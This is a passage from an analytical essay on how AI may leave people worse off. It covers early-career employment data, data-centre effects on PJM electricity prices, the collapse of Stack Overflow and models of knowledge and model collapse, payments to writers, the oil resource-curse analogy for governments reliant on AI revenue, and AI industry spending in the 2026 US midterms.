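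The 19 per cent is a relative figure. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of this age group fell by about 11 per cent in the exposed occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the others. Firms seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them. The losses occurred mainly where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where they use it to assist workers.

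Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their findings are descriptive and do not estimate what AI caused. The pattern remains when they exclude technology firms or account for interest rates and remote work. However, it shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. Some of it was also visible before generative AI was widely used.

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no spike in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one added almost two percentage points to the rate, but the increase was still not significant. The rate for graduates aged 22 to 25 was 7.3 per cent, according to Reporter.gr's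 *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη «σκοτώνει» θέσεις εργασίας για τους αποφοίτους πανεπιστημίων;* (2026). That is higher than in 2025 but within the range of 6.3 to 7.8 per cent that TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* gives for summers since 2022.

Both findings can be true, because a graduate who would have become a programmer may take a hospital job instead, which lowers employment in an exposed occupation and raises it in another without adding to unemployment. A household survey also includes few recent graduates, so it could miss a modest effect. Neither result shows what young people earned in the jobs they took instead, so we can't tell whether they fell below their baseline.

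Remote work is the main rival explanation. Companies may hesitate to hire beginners they cannot train in person, and many jobs that people can do from home are also exposed to AI. The Daily Upside's *Don't Blame AI for College-Grad Unemployment* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York attributes 64 per cent of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since the pandemic to remote work. David Deming, a Harvard economist quoted in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), points out that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT appeared. That earlier start cannot explain why the gap has kept widening since, though remote work might.

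Wages show no sign yet of falling towards the cost of computing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employment has adjusted but base pay has not. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), real hourly earnings in exposed occupations rose by about 3 per cent for graduates and for workers aged 30 to 49, and did not change significantly for workers under 30. This fits the early part of Korinek and Suh's curve, where automation raises wages, but it would also fit if AI never replaces most workers. If AI is causing the change in employment, the people losing out now are those at the start of their careers. They would have become the next generation of experts, so a firm that stops hiring them may lower its own disagreement point ten years later.

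### Data centres and electricity bills

Restrepo's guarantee for workers fails if AI competes with people for another scarce resource, as it already does for electricity. The best documented case is the wholesale electricity market run by PJM Interconnection, which covers all or part of 13 American states and Washington, D.C. PJM holds capacity auctions, in which power plant owners offer to have their plants available in a future year. When expected demand is high relative to the supply of plants, the price rises for every buyer, and utilities pass the cost on to their customers.

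Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimates that the total cost of the four most recent auctions would have been $29.4 billion, or 46 per cent, lower without data centres, according to Utility Dive. For the July 2026 auction alone, it estimates a difference of $6.3 billion out of $16.4 billion.

These percentages apply to capacity charges, not household bills. Utility Dive (2026) reports that capacity costs due to data centres made up 9 per cent of PJM's wholesale power price between January and July 2026, or $10.48 per megawatt-hour. If the full amount were passed on, a household using 10 megawatt-hours a year, close to the American average, would pay about $105 more a year. Southern Maryland News Net's *Data Center Power Demand Expected to Add Billions in Costs Across Maryland* (2026) notes that the actual effect varies by state, utility and customer.

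The wholesale price was 46 per cent higher than in the same months of the previous year, rising from $79.57 to $116.53. Even if the whole $10.48 attributed to data centres had been new in 2026, it would explain less than a third of the increase. But that estimate may be too low, because it leaves out whatever data centres added to the price of the energy itself and to the cost of power lines. Lapp (2026), who represents Maryland's household customers, calls energy costs the "unsung villain" of data centre growth. He also says Marylanders are bearing $2 billion of transmission costs with little or no data centre demand in the state to share them.

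Of the $6.5 billion in costs that the monitor attributed to data centres in the December 2025 auction, about $6.2 billion came from facilities that had not yet been built but could open by the delivery year, according to Utility Dive. If some of them never open, households will have paid to keep power plants available for demand that never came. Data centres also run many services besides AI, including email, banking and video, so AI's share of the cost is smaller than the total.

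New demand can lower other people's electricity bills as well as raise them. Suppose a grid has fixed costs of $100 million a year and sells a million megawatt-hours, or $100 of fixed costs per megawatt-hour. If a data centre buys another 250,000 megawatt-hours and needs no new equipment, that falls to $80. If it needs equipment costing $50 million a year, and the utility spreads that cost over all customers, it rises to $120. Data centres can therefore help households where the grid has spare capacity, and harm them where the grid is short of plants and lines and the rules make all customers share the cost of new ones.

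Higher capacity payments go to the owners of power plants, not to AI companies, which also pay the higher price. In that respect, households are like the tenants whose rents went up. However, households cannot easily leave the grid, and they pay whether or not they use AI. For a household that gets nothing from AI, this is the clearest financial loss the evidence supports, although it is small compared with what many users say chatbots are worth to them.

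Regulators can shift some of the cost back to data centres. In July 2025, Ohio's utilities commission ordered large new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85 per cent of the power they had reserved, for up to 12 years, even if they used less. This protects other customers if a data centre closes early or never reaches full capacity, but it does not lower the price in PJM's capacity auction. Lapp wants PJM to change how it allocates transmission costs and to exclude data centres from the auction unless they bring their own new power plants. The plants would have to be new because a private contract with an existing plant would leave fewer plants for everybody else.

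## Informational extraction: training on and displacing human knowledge

People who write for a living or a hobby can lose money to AI without ever using it, as households can through their electricity bills. Companies train LLMs on books, news reports and forum posts, then sell products that people consult instead. Kévin Carillon calls this parasitism in *L’intelligence artificielle générative est un gigantesque parasite* (2026), arguing that AI companies took what others had produced and now sell systems "liable to upend the activities from which they draw those resources". He borrows the idea from the philosopher Michel Serres, who noted that in French *parasite* also means the crackle on a telephone line. For Serres, a parasite enters an existing relationship, lives on what it did not produce and disturbs the relationship.

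Carillon's charge combines copying with displacement. A recipe website still has all its recipes after an AI company copies them, and in a world without AI nobody would have paid it for a training licence. Copying alone therefore leaves the site at its no-interaction baseline, which is commensalism, even if the owner finds it unfair. Displacement can push the site below that baseline. If people ask a chatbot for the recipe instead, the site loses visitors and advertising money, and its owner may stop writing. This could happen even to a site that no AI company had copied, so paying for copying does not necessarily make up for displacement.

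### The fall of Stack Overflow

The best documented case is Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask technical questions and other programmers answer them for nothing. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives these counts from the site's public database:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT released) | 109,120 |
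| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The counts exclude deleted questions, so they change a little over time. PPC Land reported 1,442 questions for July 2026, and a later query returned 1,175. Users have had longer to delete old questions than new ones, so the true fall is probably steeper than the counts show.

del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, estimated how much of the early fall was due to ChatGPT. They compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites that had less to lose. Two were Russian and Chinese programming forums, whose users could not easily get access to ChatGPT, and two were mathematics forums, because ChatGPT was still bad at advanced mathematics. Six months after the release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25 per cent relative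 to these sites. The researchers consider this a lower bound, since ChatGPT probably drew some people away from the other four as well. The fall was larger for the most widely used programming languages, on which ChatGPT had the most training data.

That estimate stops in May 2023, and the later collapse is harder to attribute. Stack Overflow's weekly posts (questions and answers) were already falling by roughly 7,000 a year, from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022. At that pace, the site would still have received about 33,000 posts a week in September 2026. It received fewer than 1,000 questions in the whole month, so the earlier trend explains only part of the fall.

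Many users blame hostile moderators for the site's decline, according to Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall*. The moderators were strict long before 2022, so they cannot explain why the decline suddenly accelerated, but they may explain why people left so readily once they had an alternative. The share of surveyed developers who used AI tools rose from 44 per cent in 2023 to 79 per cent in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found no comparable decline on Reddit, where people come more for company, so a general loss of interest in online forums is an unlikely cause.

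Han and colleagues also looked at which questions disappeared. They had an AI model grade 54,600 questions, mainly about Python, by difficulty. The share of basic questions fell from about a third before ChatGPT to 6.7 per cent three years later, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15 to 53.8 per cent. Han and colleagues conclude that AI erodes easy, accessible knowledge first, while harder and rarer knowledge persists.

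"Persists" is too strong, because these are shares of a collapsing total. If the same shares held for the whole site, advanced questions would have fallen from about 16,000 a month to about 2,200. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues likewise found that experts cut back about as much as beginners in the first six months and that the votes that posts received hardly changed, so the site lost more than homework questions.

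### Lost or only moved?

A chatbot is usually better than Stack Overflow for a programmer with an error message, because it answers in seconds and doesn't close the question as a duplicate. But it leaves no public record for someone who has the same problem two years later. On Stack Overflow, she would have found the answer, along with objections and perhaps a warning that it no longer works in the current version. KIberblick describes the same loss inside companies, where five colleagues now ask their AI agents the same question and get five slightly different answers.

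The knowledge may still exist in private chats and company wikis. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, warn that no count from a single platform can distinguish knowledge that has vanished from knowledge that has moved out of sight. *Coding Alone?* (2026) followed the same developers over time on GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code. It found that their output had become less closely tied to participation in public reviews, comments and discussions, though contact with new people and other projects fell less than other kinds of participation. These findings make it less likely that people have simply switched to another public site.

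*The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* raises the possibility that generative AI also helps users answer a wider range of each other's questions, but on Stack Overflow any such effect has been far too small to offset the loss.

### Fewer visits to websites

Many websites depend on visits from readers. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in October 2025 that human page views had fallen by roughly 8 per cent over several months compared with the same period in 2024. It had first improved its method for detecting bots, some of which had passed for people. It blamed the fall on AI answers in search engines and chatbots, and on young people looking things up on social video platforms. Wikipedia sells no advertising, but it recruits its volunteers and donors from its readers. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar,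 2026) cites evidence that people both read and write less on Wikipedia in the areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute for it.

The Pew Research Center tracked the Google searches of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of visits, compared with 15 per cent when there was no summary. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1 per cent of those visits. Some of this gap may come from differences in the searches, because summaries appear more often for full questions, and someone who only wants to know the boiling point of ethanol might not click on anything even without a summary.

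Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, compares how many pages an AI company's crawlers read with how many visitors the company sends back. In July 2025, Google read about 5 pages for each visitor it sent, OpenAI about 1,100 and Anthropic about 38,000, down from about 287,000 in January. These ratios overstate the imbalance because clicks from a phone app often carry no record of where they came from. Cloudflare also has a financial interest in the issue, since it sells a service that lets sites charge AI crawlers. The ratios are also weak evidence of harm, because crawling uses some of a site's server capacity, but the site loses readers only if people use the AI's answer instead of visiting.

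### A model of knowledge collapse

Acemoglu and colleagues ask where this could lead if each person does what is best for herself. In their model, a successful decision takes both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and context-specific knowledge, such as the symptoms of one patient. The process runs as follows:

1. A doctor who works through a difficult case learns about her patient and also adds a little to what all doctors know. Only the first matters to her when she decides how hard to work.
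2. An AI agent then gives her accurate advice about the patient. Her own effort now adds less, so she makes less of it.
3. Doctors together add less to general knowledge. New diseases and treatments keep making the old knowledge out of date, so the stock shrinks.
4. With less general knowledge, the details of a case tell a doctor less, so working through them is worth even less to her.

The model measures knowledge as precision, which is high when errors are small, and a guess counts as right if it falls within a fixed distance of the truth. At a precision of 1, a guess is right 68 per cent of the time, and one more unit of precision adds 16 percentage points. If the AI has already brought the doctor to a precision of 4, she is right 95 per cent of the time, and the same extra unit adds only 2 points. The model multiplies this gain by the chance that general knowledge is right, so halving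 that chance halves the benefit of her effort.

Let *K* be the stock of general knowledge, *C* what people add to it in one period, and *u* how quickly the world changes. In slightly simplified notation, the stock in the next period, *K*′, follows from

1/*K*′ = 1/(*K* + *C*) + *u*

Suppose *u* is 0.1 and *K* is 5. If people keep adding 5, the stock rises to 10 and change brings it back down to 5 each time. If AI cuts their contribution to 0.5, the stock falls towards 2, even if their contribution then stays at 0.5. In the model, they contribute even less over time, because effort brings less benefit as the stock falls.

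If people respond strongly enough, the model can have two stable outcomes, one with plenty of general knowledge and one with none, with a tipping point between them. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, so a community that used to be safely above it may now lose all its general knowledge. Above a certain level of accuracy, the high-knowledge outcome disappears and every community ends up with no general knowledge, although its members still receive excellent personal advice.

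Each user in this model is right to take the advice, given what everyone else does. As with TikTok, users are harmed by what other people do, which here is learning less. Welfare first rises as AI becomes more accurate and can then fall, so the best accuracy may be below what is technically possible. Better ways of pooling what people learn always raise welfare. The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper by Acemoglu and his co-authors, draws a drastic policy from it: a temporary moratorium on agentic AI to rebuild general knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy.

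### Would people really stop learning?

The case for such a policy depends on how much less people learn when AI advises them, and Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate that. Kallel and El Louadi regard it as the key unknown in the model. They point out that professional standards, curiosity or an employer's rules could keep people learning even when the benefit to them no longer justifies the effort. People might also spend the time they save on harder problems and share what they find, and if they did so on a large scale, the mechanism would fail.

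The number of advanced questions on Stack Overflow seems to have fallen, even though their share has grown. The site therefore offers no sign that people are redirecting their effort into public work on harder problems, though they may be doing so elsewhere.

In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that each generation in the model consists of identical individuals who live for one period and never overlap with the next generation. Robbins argues that overlapping generations and differing preferences would change the results on stability. This seems right but incomplete. A retired engineer who enjoys helping beginners does not stop because AI has lowered the return on her effort. But Stack Overflow had many such people, and they can't help there when beginners stop posting questions.

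The basic model also assumes that AI supplies no general knowledge. Real chatbots explain how diseases work as well as what to do about a patient, and some students in the learning experiments gained from such explanations. Acemoglu and colleagues report similar results when AI also helps to pool general knowledge. The collapse is therefore possible under fairly broad assumptions, but nobody knows whether any real profession is near the tipping point. The 25 per cent fall on Stack Overflow cannot answer that question, because it measures what people post rather than what they know.

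### Does the process limit itself?

Mills (2025), in *Replaced by bots?*, thinks AI is destroying its own food supply, human writing, by weakening people's reasons to write, whether money, recognition or self-expression. He compares people to wheat and dairy cattle, which farmers live off but do not compete with.

AI companies have less reason to look after the public web than a farmer has to look after his herd, because none of them owns it. If one company paid to keep a forum alive, its competitors could train on the same posts. Each company would therefore rather somebody else paid, even if all of them would be worse off without the forum. A monopolist would not have this problem, so competition between AI companies may harm writers even though it protects customers from high prices.

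A large AI company can also collect training data privately from its users. When programmers ask a chatbot for help instead of posting their problems in public, the company that runs it sees the questions and often sees whether the answers worked. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that this could entrench whichever company was first, because it learns from its users while the open data its rivals need shrinks. The loss of public data would then hurt competitors before it hurt the company. It would also weaken the open-weight models that limit what a dominant supplier can charge.

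The basic version of the knowledge-collapse model has no such limit, because the AI's accuracy stays fixed as general knowledge disappears. In reality, AI advice about a new programming framework would probably get worse if people stopped writing about it, which would give them more reason to work things out for themselves. That would slow the loss of knowledge, but possibly too late. In the model, effort is useful only when there is general knowledge to combine it with, so a community that has fallen below the tipping point can stay there even if the AI vanishes.

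### What happens when models train on their own output

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, tested what happens when AI-written text entirely replaces human text in training. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

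When each AI model is trained on text written by the previous one, rare facts are the first to be lost. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 mentions a certain plant, and each model is trained on 1,000 sentences from its predecessor. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them mentions the plant, in which case neither that model nor later ones will learn about it. Each generation loses a few more rare facts, and errors accumulate. The damage was much smaller when researchers kept a tenth of the original human text in every round of training.

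Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, studied the more realistic case in which new AI text joins the old human text instead of replacing it. In a simple statistical model, the error after *n* generations is *n* times the original error if each generation's data replaces the last. If the data accumulates, the error stays below

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6

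or about 1.64 times the original, however many generations follow. Experiments with small language models, images and molecules gave the same pattern. Since no company has to throw away the human text it already has, model collapse is a weaker limit on AI than Mills suggests. But an archive from 2022 contains nothing about software released in 2026. Keeping it stops a model from getting worse at what it knew without teaching it anything new.

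People also learn from AI output and repeat it. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues) models an AI that trains on people's beliefs and feeds the result back to them. If the AI updates too quickly, no way of weighting its sources reliably improves what people learn across different settings. Slower updating can reliably improve learning, and so can separate systems trained on local or specialised data. Replacing these systems with a single global one makes learning worse in at least one respect.

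### Who gets paid

AI companies have begun to pay for text, sometimes under pressure from court rulings. In June 2025, a federal judge in California, William Alsup, ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train models on books it had bought, but could not keep a permanent library of pirated ones. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle with authors and publishers, about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books.

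Alsup compared the authors' fear of competition from AI to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well produces rival books. Two days later, Vince Chhabria, a judge on the same court, rejected that comparison. He ruled for Meta because the authors suing it offered too little evidence, but he thought training could often be illegal when AI-generated works flood the market and leave authors with less reason to write. The judges disagreed over whether the law should consider displacement. The settlement pays only for past copying from pirate libraries.

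Companies have also signed licences without a trial. In 2024, Google reportedly agreed to pay Reddit about $60 million a year, and OpenAI signed a five-year deal with the newspaper publisher News Corp, reportedly worth more than $250 million. OpenAI also reached an agreement with Stack Overflow that year. Stack Overflow's income grew even as activity on its public forum dwindled. Techzine's *What does the drought at Stack Overflow teach us?* quotes the site's owner as reporting that the combined revenue of Stack Overflow and a sister company rose 12 per cent to $95 million, and crediting mainly Stack Overflow for the growth.

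The volunteers who wrote the answers got none of the licence money. When some tried to delete their posts in protest at the OpenAI deal, Stack Overflow restored the posts and suspended accounts. In biological terms, these hosts detected what they saw as exploitation and tried to withdraw the resource, but the platform controlled it. The company may be above its baseline, but most of the community that made the site valuable has gone.

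Paying for old text does not give anyone a reason to write more. The payment is economic rent, because the archive would exist without it. Suppose a local newspaper loses $50,000 a year in advertising because readers rely on AI summaries. A one-off payment of $100,000 for its archive covers two years of losses but does not make next year's reporting worth the cost. A high enough fee for each new article an AI uses would make it worthwhile. Mills proposes that universities negotiate together to supply core training data. This would also help with bargaining, since an AI company can do without almost any single author but not so easily without all of them.

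### Can AI do without new human text?

Writers can demand payment only as long as AI companies need what they write. Synthetic data, which AI systems generate themselves, reduces that need, and so does reinforcement learning in areas where a computer can check the answer. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero used only the rules of Go and games against itself to learn to play better than any person. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model, R1-Zero, that improved its score on a mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71 per cent through trial and error, without first studying worked solutions written for the purpose. However, R1-Zero was built on a model already trained on an enormous amount of human text.

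Programming suits this method well. An AI agent can read the source code of a new library, try it out and see whether the program runs, so it may not need Stack Overflow discussions of the library. KIberblick considers it an open question whether documentation and code are enough. If they are, the collapse of Stack Overflow does AI companies little harm, and those who hope that the companies' need for data will make them protect such communities are mistaken.

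The outcome could still be good for readers. In an extension of the knowledge-collapse model, Acemoglu and colleagues let AI produce general knowledge without human effort. As long as this knowledge is an imperfect substitute for human effort, a collapse remains possible, but it would leave some general knowledge instead of none. The extension does not determine who may use that knowledge or at what price. Solutions that an AI company keeps private help the next programmer less than solutions posted on a public forum did.

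Text that reports new facts is harder to replace, because an AI model cannot work out what a town council decided last night or how patients feel on a new drug unless a person or sensor records it. People who report new facts therefore have more bargaining power than people who explain well-known ones, provided they can keep the facts from being copied for free. A newspaper can put its reports behind a paywall, but once the council's decision is known, any chatbot can repeat it, because copyright protects the wording of a report and not the facts in it.

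## Political capture: governments that need AI revenue more than citizens

The remedies for lost wages, unpaid writers and rising electricity bills mostly depend on governments. A parliament can tax the owners of data centres or change copyright law, much as Ohio's utilities commission made new data centres pay for the power they reserve. A society that can respond like this is hard to exploit, so AI could become parasitic on a whole society only if its government stopped protecting it. That could happen if AI companies captured the government and got it to serve them instead of its citizens, or if the government came to need AI revenue more than it needed citizens.

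### Why governments serve their citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing power. People influence governments openly by voting and protesting, but they also have influence because governments need them. A government that relies on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials has to keep them educated and reasonably cooperative, whatever it thinks of them. Even a dictator needs people to staff the secret police, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. The paper suggests that the influence people have from being needed may matter more than elections, and that people underrate it because nobody has ever seen a state without it.

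Automation would weaken these ties. Governments would collect more of their taxes from AI companies and less from workers. Drones and surveillance software could do much of the work of soldiers and police, and AI systems could draft and interpret laws that few people understood. Governments would have reasons to allow this, since software costs less than officials and a country that refused to automate its army might fall behind its rivals.

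Suppose a government raises 100 a year, 80 of it from taxes on people's work and spending. A general strike that halved those taxes would cost it 40 per cent of its revenue. If AI companies later pay 180 a year and people pay 20, the same strike would cost it only 5 per cent. People would have lost most of their leverage, which is the ability to withhold something the other party needs. Hosts in biology also rely on leverage, and *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* cites research showing that partners often stop cooperating once one of them no longer needs the other.

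The government in the second case has twice as much money, though, and might build better hospitals with it. Its citizens could then live well while having less and less say, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even their basic needs. Only the absolute kind clearly leaves people below their no-interaction baseline, although someone who values self-government for its own sake might say the relative kind does too. Relative disempowerment is dangerous mainly because people would depend on the government's generosity and have no way to enforce it.

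Pensioners are an obvious counterexample. Few work and hardly any fight, yet many democracies treat them generously because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners have allies whom the government does need: their working children and everyone who expects to retire. A population in which nobody worked would have no such allies. But the example shows that votes can protect people who contribute little, so the argument holds only if elections also weaken.

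Kulveit and colleagues think elections would weaken because each loss of citizens' power makes the next more likely. Companies that replace workers grow richer and can spend more on politics, while the workers have less money to oppose them with. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress while people lose power. That is a strong assumption, because chip factories and data centres need stable electricity grids, functioning courts and paying customers. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, so a country that impoverished its consumers might struggle to pay for the next generation of AI.

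### The comparison with oil states

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument, which they call the intelligence curse, based on the history of states that rely on oil revenue. A government that builds a school usually gets some of the money back, because educated people earn more and pay more tax. A government that relies on oil gets little back, so it has less reason to build the school. Drago and Laine expect the curse to be worse with AI, since oil runs out and still needs some people to extract it.

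But oil states differ widely in how well they provide for their citizens. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and a single ruler had governed each since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who study oil states, explain such differences by arguing that rulers who fear a revolt buy support with schools and clinics, while those who feel secure keep the money. Citizens who pay no tax can therefore still have leverage, as long as they could overthrow the government. Drago and Laine doubt that this leverage would protect people from a government with AI surveillance and armed drones.

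*What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2013) reviews the research and finds robust evidence that oil helps dictatorships last. No country with a high income from oil and gas had successfully become a democracy between 1960 and the time of the review. One analysis it cites combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and also concluded that oil harms democracy.

The evidence is much less clear for countries that are already democratic, as most of those with large AI companies are. Some studies find that oil makes democracies more stable, and others find no effect. Ross's work finds that oil can help bring down democracies in poor and middle-income countries. There are too few oil-rich democracies to settle the question. Within democracies, windfalls tend to keep local politicians in office longer. In Brazil, a 10 per cent rise in federal transfers to a municipality went with a rise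 of 10 to 12 percentage points in the corruption that auditors found.

Researchers also disagree about how oil has these effects. Drago and Laine's comparison relies on the idea that people who pay tax demand more from their government. A field experiment in Indonesia supports this idea, since people monitored public officials more closely after a "taxation" treatment but not after a "windfall" treatment. But Ross calls the evidence across countries somewhat fragile, and a rival explanation is that oil money makes power more valuable, so rulers try harder to keep it. If the rival explanation is right, a government could keep taxing its citizens as well as AI companies and still become less accountable.

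### Is there a resource curse at all?

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, think the resource curse is a statistical mistake. A country may have both a dictator and a large oil sector because of something else in its history, so comparing it with other countries can mislead. They followed countries over long periods, with data going back to 1800, and found that growing reliance on resources did not make a country more authoritarian. Many of their results pointed to a resource blessing.

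Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the link between oil and democracy depends on the period. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil did so at more than twice the rate of the others. Haber and Menaldo had noticed that many oil states became somewhat more democratic over time. Andersen and Ross reply that this trend shows little on its own, because countries without oil democratised further and faster.

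They attribute the change to ownership, arguing that oil protected dictators only once they controlled the income from it. Until the late 1960s, a few large international companies kept most of the profit from oil in non-Western countries. In the 1970s, governments seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts, which gave rulers the money to spend.

### Why Norway escaped

Norway began producing oil in 1973 and stayed a rich democracy. According to *Mineral Rents and Social Development in Norway* (Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, 2011), the country already had a long democratic tradition, an effective civil service and a labour movement with an interest in sharing the wealth. Many groups could stop any one of them from grabbing it. Most voters also gained more from public services than from tax cuts, which would have favoured the rich, so Norway spent much of the money on welfare.

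*Oil Wealth Dissatisfaction and Political Trust in Norway* (Listhaug, 2005) describes how the Norwegian state took part in oil production, taxed oil heavily and later put much of the income into a fund invested abroad. UCLA Luskin's *Can Norway Keep Its Democratic Edge Amid Rising Inequality?* reports that Norway's democratic accountability has remained remarkably high, even as voters argue over taxes on wealth and the fund's investments.

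A country that depends on oil revenue may be able to sustain democracy even if it starts without good institutions. Timor-Leste became independent in 2002 with few working institutions and one of the most oil-dependent economies in the world. Its petroleum fund paid for about 85 per cent of government spending between 2008 and 2022. It has nevertheless held free elections, and power has passed peacefully between rival parties several times. A plausible reason is that its main parties believed in democracy and none was strong enough to dominate the others.

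### What would carry over to AI

Norway had democratic institutions long before it found oil, just as the United States and most of Europe had them long before they had AI companies. This is probably the best reason to doubt that AI revenue would make these countries resemble Equatorial Guinea. But Norway still needed its people to work after it found oil. Mehlum and colleagues report that the share of adults in the labour force rose from about 65 to 80 per cent between 1970 and 2006, as the state paid for childcare and education and many more women took jobs. A labour movement can defend a share of the national wealth because its members can strike. If AI did most of the work, democratic institutions might remain while workers lost this leverage, which had helped keep governments accountable.

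The comparison with oil is weaker on ownership. Most leading AI companies are private, so their profits go first to shareholders, as oil profits went to foreign companies before the 1970s. If Andersen and Ross are right, private ownership makes governments less likely to use AI income to free themselves from voters. However, shareholders can use the profits to influence the government. Restrepo's proposal to treat computing as a public resource would reduce that danger and give workers a share of the gains. But it would also give the government control of the income, and oil began to protect dictators when governments had that control. Public ownership therefore looks much safer in a country like Norway than in one where voters cannot remove the government. Paying the income directly to citizens, as Alaska does with part of its oil wealth, would leave politicians less to control, although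 a later government could stop the payments.

Oil states also sell mainly to foreigners, whereas AI companies sell a great deal to people and businesses in the countries where they operate. Those customers have some leverage as long as they have money to spend.

### Election money in 2026

The United States is far from living on AI revenue. More than four-fifths of federal revenue comes from income and payroll taxes on individuals. Capture by companies is the more immediate possibility, and the congressional elections of November 2026 put it to a test. Two networks of super PACs, American political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums, were fighting over AI regulation. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) gives these figures:

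| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Donors include | Investor Marc Andreessen, OpenAI president Greg Brockman | Anthropic, its co-founder Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's success rate is misleading because many of its candidates were in safe seats. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counts spending by the AI and cryptocurrency industries together. Candidates backed by the industries' super PACs lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by 4 November. Across all 12 races, the super PACs spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side.

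AI super PACs lost their biggest general-election bet in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts their spending there at $4.8 million, in support of a Republican senator who lost in a state Donald Trump had won by 18 points two years earlier.

Voters' hostility to AI helped defeat Republicans backed by technology companies in the 2026 midterms. In an exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger about data centres helped Democrats win control of Congress. AI super PACs expected the backlash and changed tactics before the vote, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). But Democrats did well everywhere,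 so some of the Republicans backed by technology companies would have lost anyway.

The industry did win one prominent fight. In June, Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, and he lost a Democratic primary for Congress. Other legislators may have taken the result as a warning. Yet Public First had spent $15 million supporting him, so the side with more money lost there too. NDTV Profit reports that the victory also cost Leading the Future a donation. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman, who had already given $25 million, withdrew a second $25 million.

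Donors can prevent regulation without winning many seats, because most bills need 60 of the 100 senators' votes, so 41 senators can block one. But the candidates they fund may not side with them. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI rules that its donors oppose.

The election is good evidence that American voters can still recognize a threat from AI companies and punish politicians who side with them. Less reassuringly, the best-funded campaign for stricter rules took money from one of the companies those rules would govern. Both networks promote AI, and no comparable group represented voters who wanted much less of it.

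### Governments as customers

AI companies can also gain influence by making themselves useful to governments. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic offered their chatbots to US federal agencies for $1 for the first year. A month earlier, the Department of Defense had signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The $1 offers resemble the strategy of a seller who keeps the price low until the customer's staff have lost their skills. If a ministry can no longer process benefit claims without a company's model, its officials will hesitate to fine that company. However, agencies can choose among several suppliers, and a contract is little evidence of how hard a product would be to replace.

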